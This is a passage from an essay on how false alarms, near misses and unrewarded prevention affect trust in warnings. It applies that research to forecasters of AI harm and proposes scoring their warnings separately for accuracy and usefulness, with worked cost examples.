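Another experiment, at the University of Washington, tested how false alarms affect people's willingness to take precautions. The Society for Risk Analysis's *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* reports that warnings worked best when they gave the probability. This helps a forecaster who is honest about a low risk, because her readers know from the start that the harm she warns of usually won't happen. Even without a probability, some of Trainor's respondents said that a warning could be justified if no tornado came.

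Evidence from tornado warnings suggests that false alarms reduce trust, but by less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. This evidence applies only partly to AI. Tornado warnings are frequent and local, and everyone can see whether a tornado arrived. People who hear AI warnings get a few very different forecasts from many forecasters, and may hold one forecaster's false alarm against all of them.

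### Near misses and credit for prevention

A disaster that almost happened can make the next warning less convincing. In experiments reported in 2011 by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, people who learned that a house had escaped earlier hurricanes by luck were less willing to buy flood insurance or evacuate than people who had not been told this. They seem to have taken the luck as a sign of safety. A review, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, concludes that warnings also work less well on people who have already taken a risk many times without harm. Someone who has used AI safely for years before first hearing about a danger from it may be hard to persuade.

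Dupuy suggests that near misses may also protect people by keeping them from becoming complacent. During the Cold War, the world came very close to nuclear war dozens of times, and Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that "we lucked out". Dupuy has no comparison to support his suggestion, since nobody can observe a Cold War without such scares. But near misses can both prevent complacency and encourage it, because people may interpret the same event as "it nearly happened" or as "we were fine".

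Roese, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?*, asked 1,927 Americans how much Presidents Trump and Biden deserved blame for catastrophes that had not occurred, such as an imagined nuclear attack. People assigned more blame when the researchers described the catastrophe as having nearly happened, especially if they opposed the president. Whether people believe a claim that safeguards narrowly prevented an AI disaster may likewise depend on what they already think of the company involved.

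Prevention also earns politicians little credit. Healy and Malhotra found in 2009 that US voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage, so voters were giving politicians a reason to neglect the better investment.

What people tell one another may add to the problem. *How does anonymous online peer communication affect prevention behavior?* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants could pay to lower their risk of an imaginary illness and send messages to others in their group. Their reports about going without protection were roughly accurate, but those about using it made it look substantially less effective than it was. People who pay for protection may be more inclined to mention getting ill anyway than staying well.

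None of these studies is about forecasters. No published experiment seems to have tested how people judge someone whose warning others acted on, so it is unknown whether the preparedness paradox hurts a forecaster's reputation as much as Jonas feared. Researchers could run a simple experiment in which they tell all participants that a forecaster gave an attack a 70% chance and that no attack came, but tell only half of them that companies had added safeguards.

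### Keeping two accounts

A scorer should record a warning's accuracy and usefulness separately, because people need them for different decisions. To decide whether to believe a forecaster's next probability, people need to know how accurate her earlier ones were. They also need to know what her warnings achieved if they are deciding whether to thank her or fund her work.

Weather forecasters already measure usefulness. ECMWF describes a score that is 0 if a forecast saves users no more money than knowing the long-run average would, and 1 if it saves as much as a perfect forecast. Suppose storms come in ten of 100 weeks, protection costs $1 million a week, and an unprotected storm costs $20 million. Users who know only the average should protect themselves every week, for $100 million. With perfect forecasts they would spend $10 million. A forecaster who gives 40 warnings, catching nine storms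 and missing one, brings the cost to $60 million. She has saved $40 million of a possible $90 million, for a score of 0.44, even though 31 of her warnings were false alarms.

That calculation is possible because protecting a house does not stop the storm. But safeguards against an AI attack may stop the attack itself, so the scorer has to estimate how likely the harm was without them. In the example of theories A and B, that estimate was 34%. If the safeguards cost $1 million and the attack would have cost $20 million, their estimated net benefit is 0.34 × $20 million − $1 million, or $5.8 million. If the estimate were 2%, the result would be a net loss of $600,000. The forecaster can take credit only for the part of the benefit that her warning caused.

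Scored against the 34% estimate, a no-response forecast of 70% gets a worse Brier score than one of 30%, even though the safeguards were well worth buying. The 30% forecast would also have been useful, since it was far above the 5% at which the companies should act.

One objection to judging accuracy and usefulness separately is that a forecaster will point to whichever looks better. Times and Seasons' *Three Types of Goodness and Truth* (2017) describes this happening with forecasts for public transport projects. When evidence showed that these forecasts were overwhelmingly biased, some people replied that accuracy was unimportant or mattered less than other things. A forecaster of AI harm could likewise claim accuracy when the harm occurs and usefulness when it doesn't.

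A scorer can make this harder by publishing both the accuracy and the usefulness accounts for every forecast, including those that led to wasted precautions. The forecaster should also state in advance which decision her warning is meant to inform, and someone else should estimate the costs and benefits. Keeping the accuracy account also helps the forecaster see where she went wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes how doctors can lack this feedback. If they withdraw life support because they expect a patient to die, the death appears to confirm their judgment, and they never learn whether the patient could have survived.

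Neither account shows whether the forecaster believed what she published. To test that, she could give her private estimate to an independent record keeper on the day she issues the warning, for release after the deadline. If her private estimate was 10% and her public one was 70%, readers will know that she exaggerated on purpose, even if the warning was useful.
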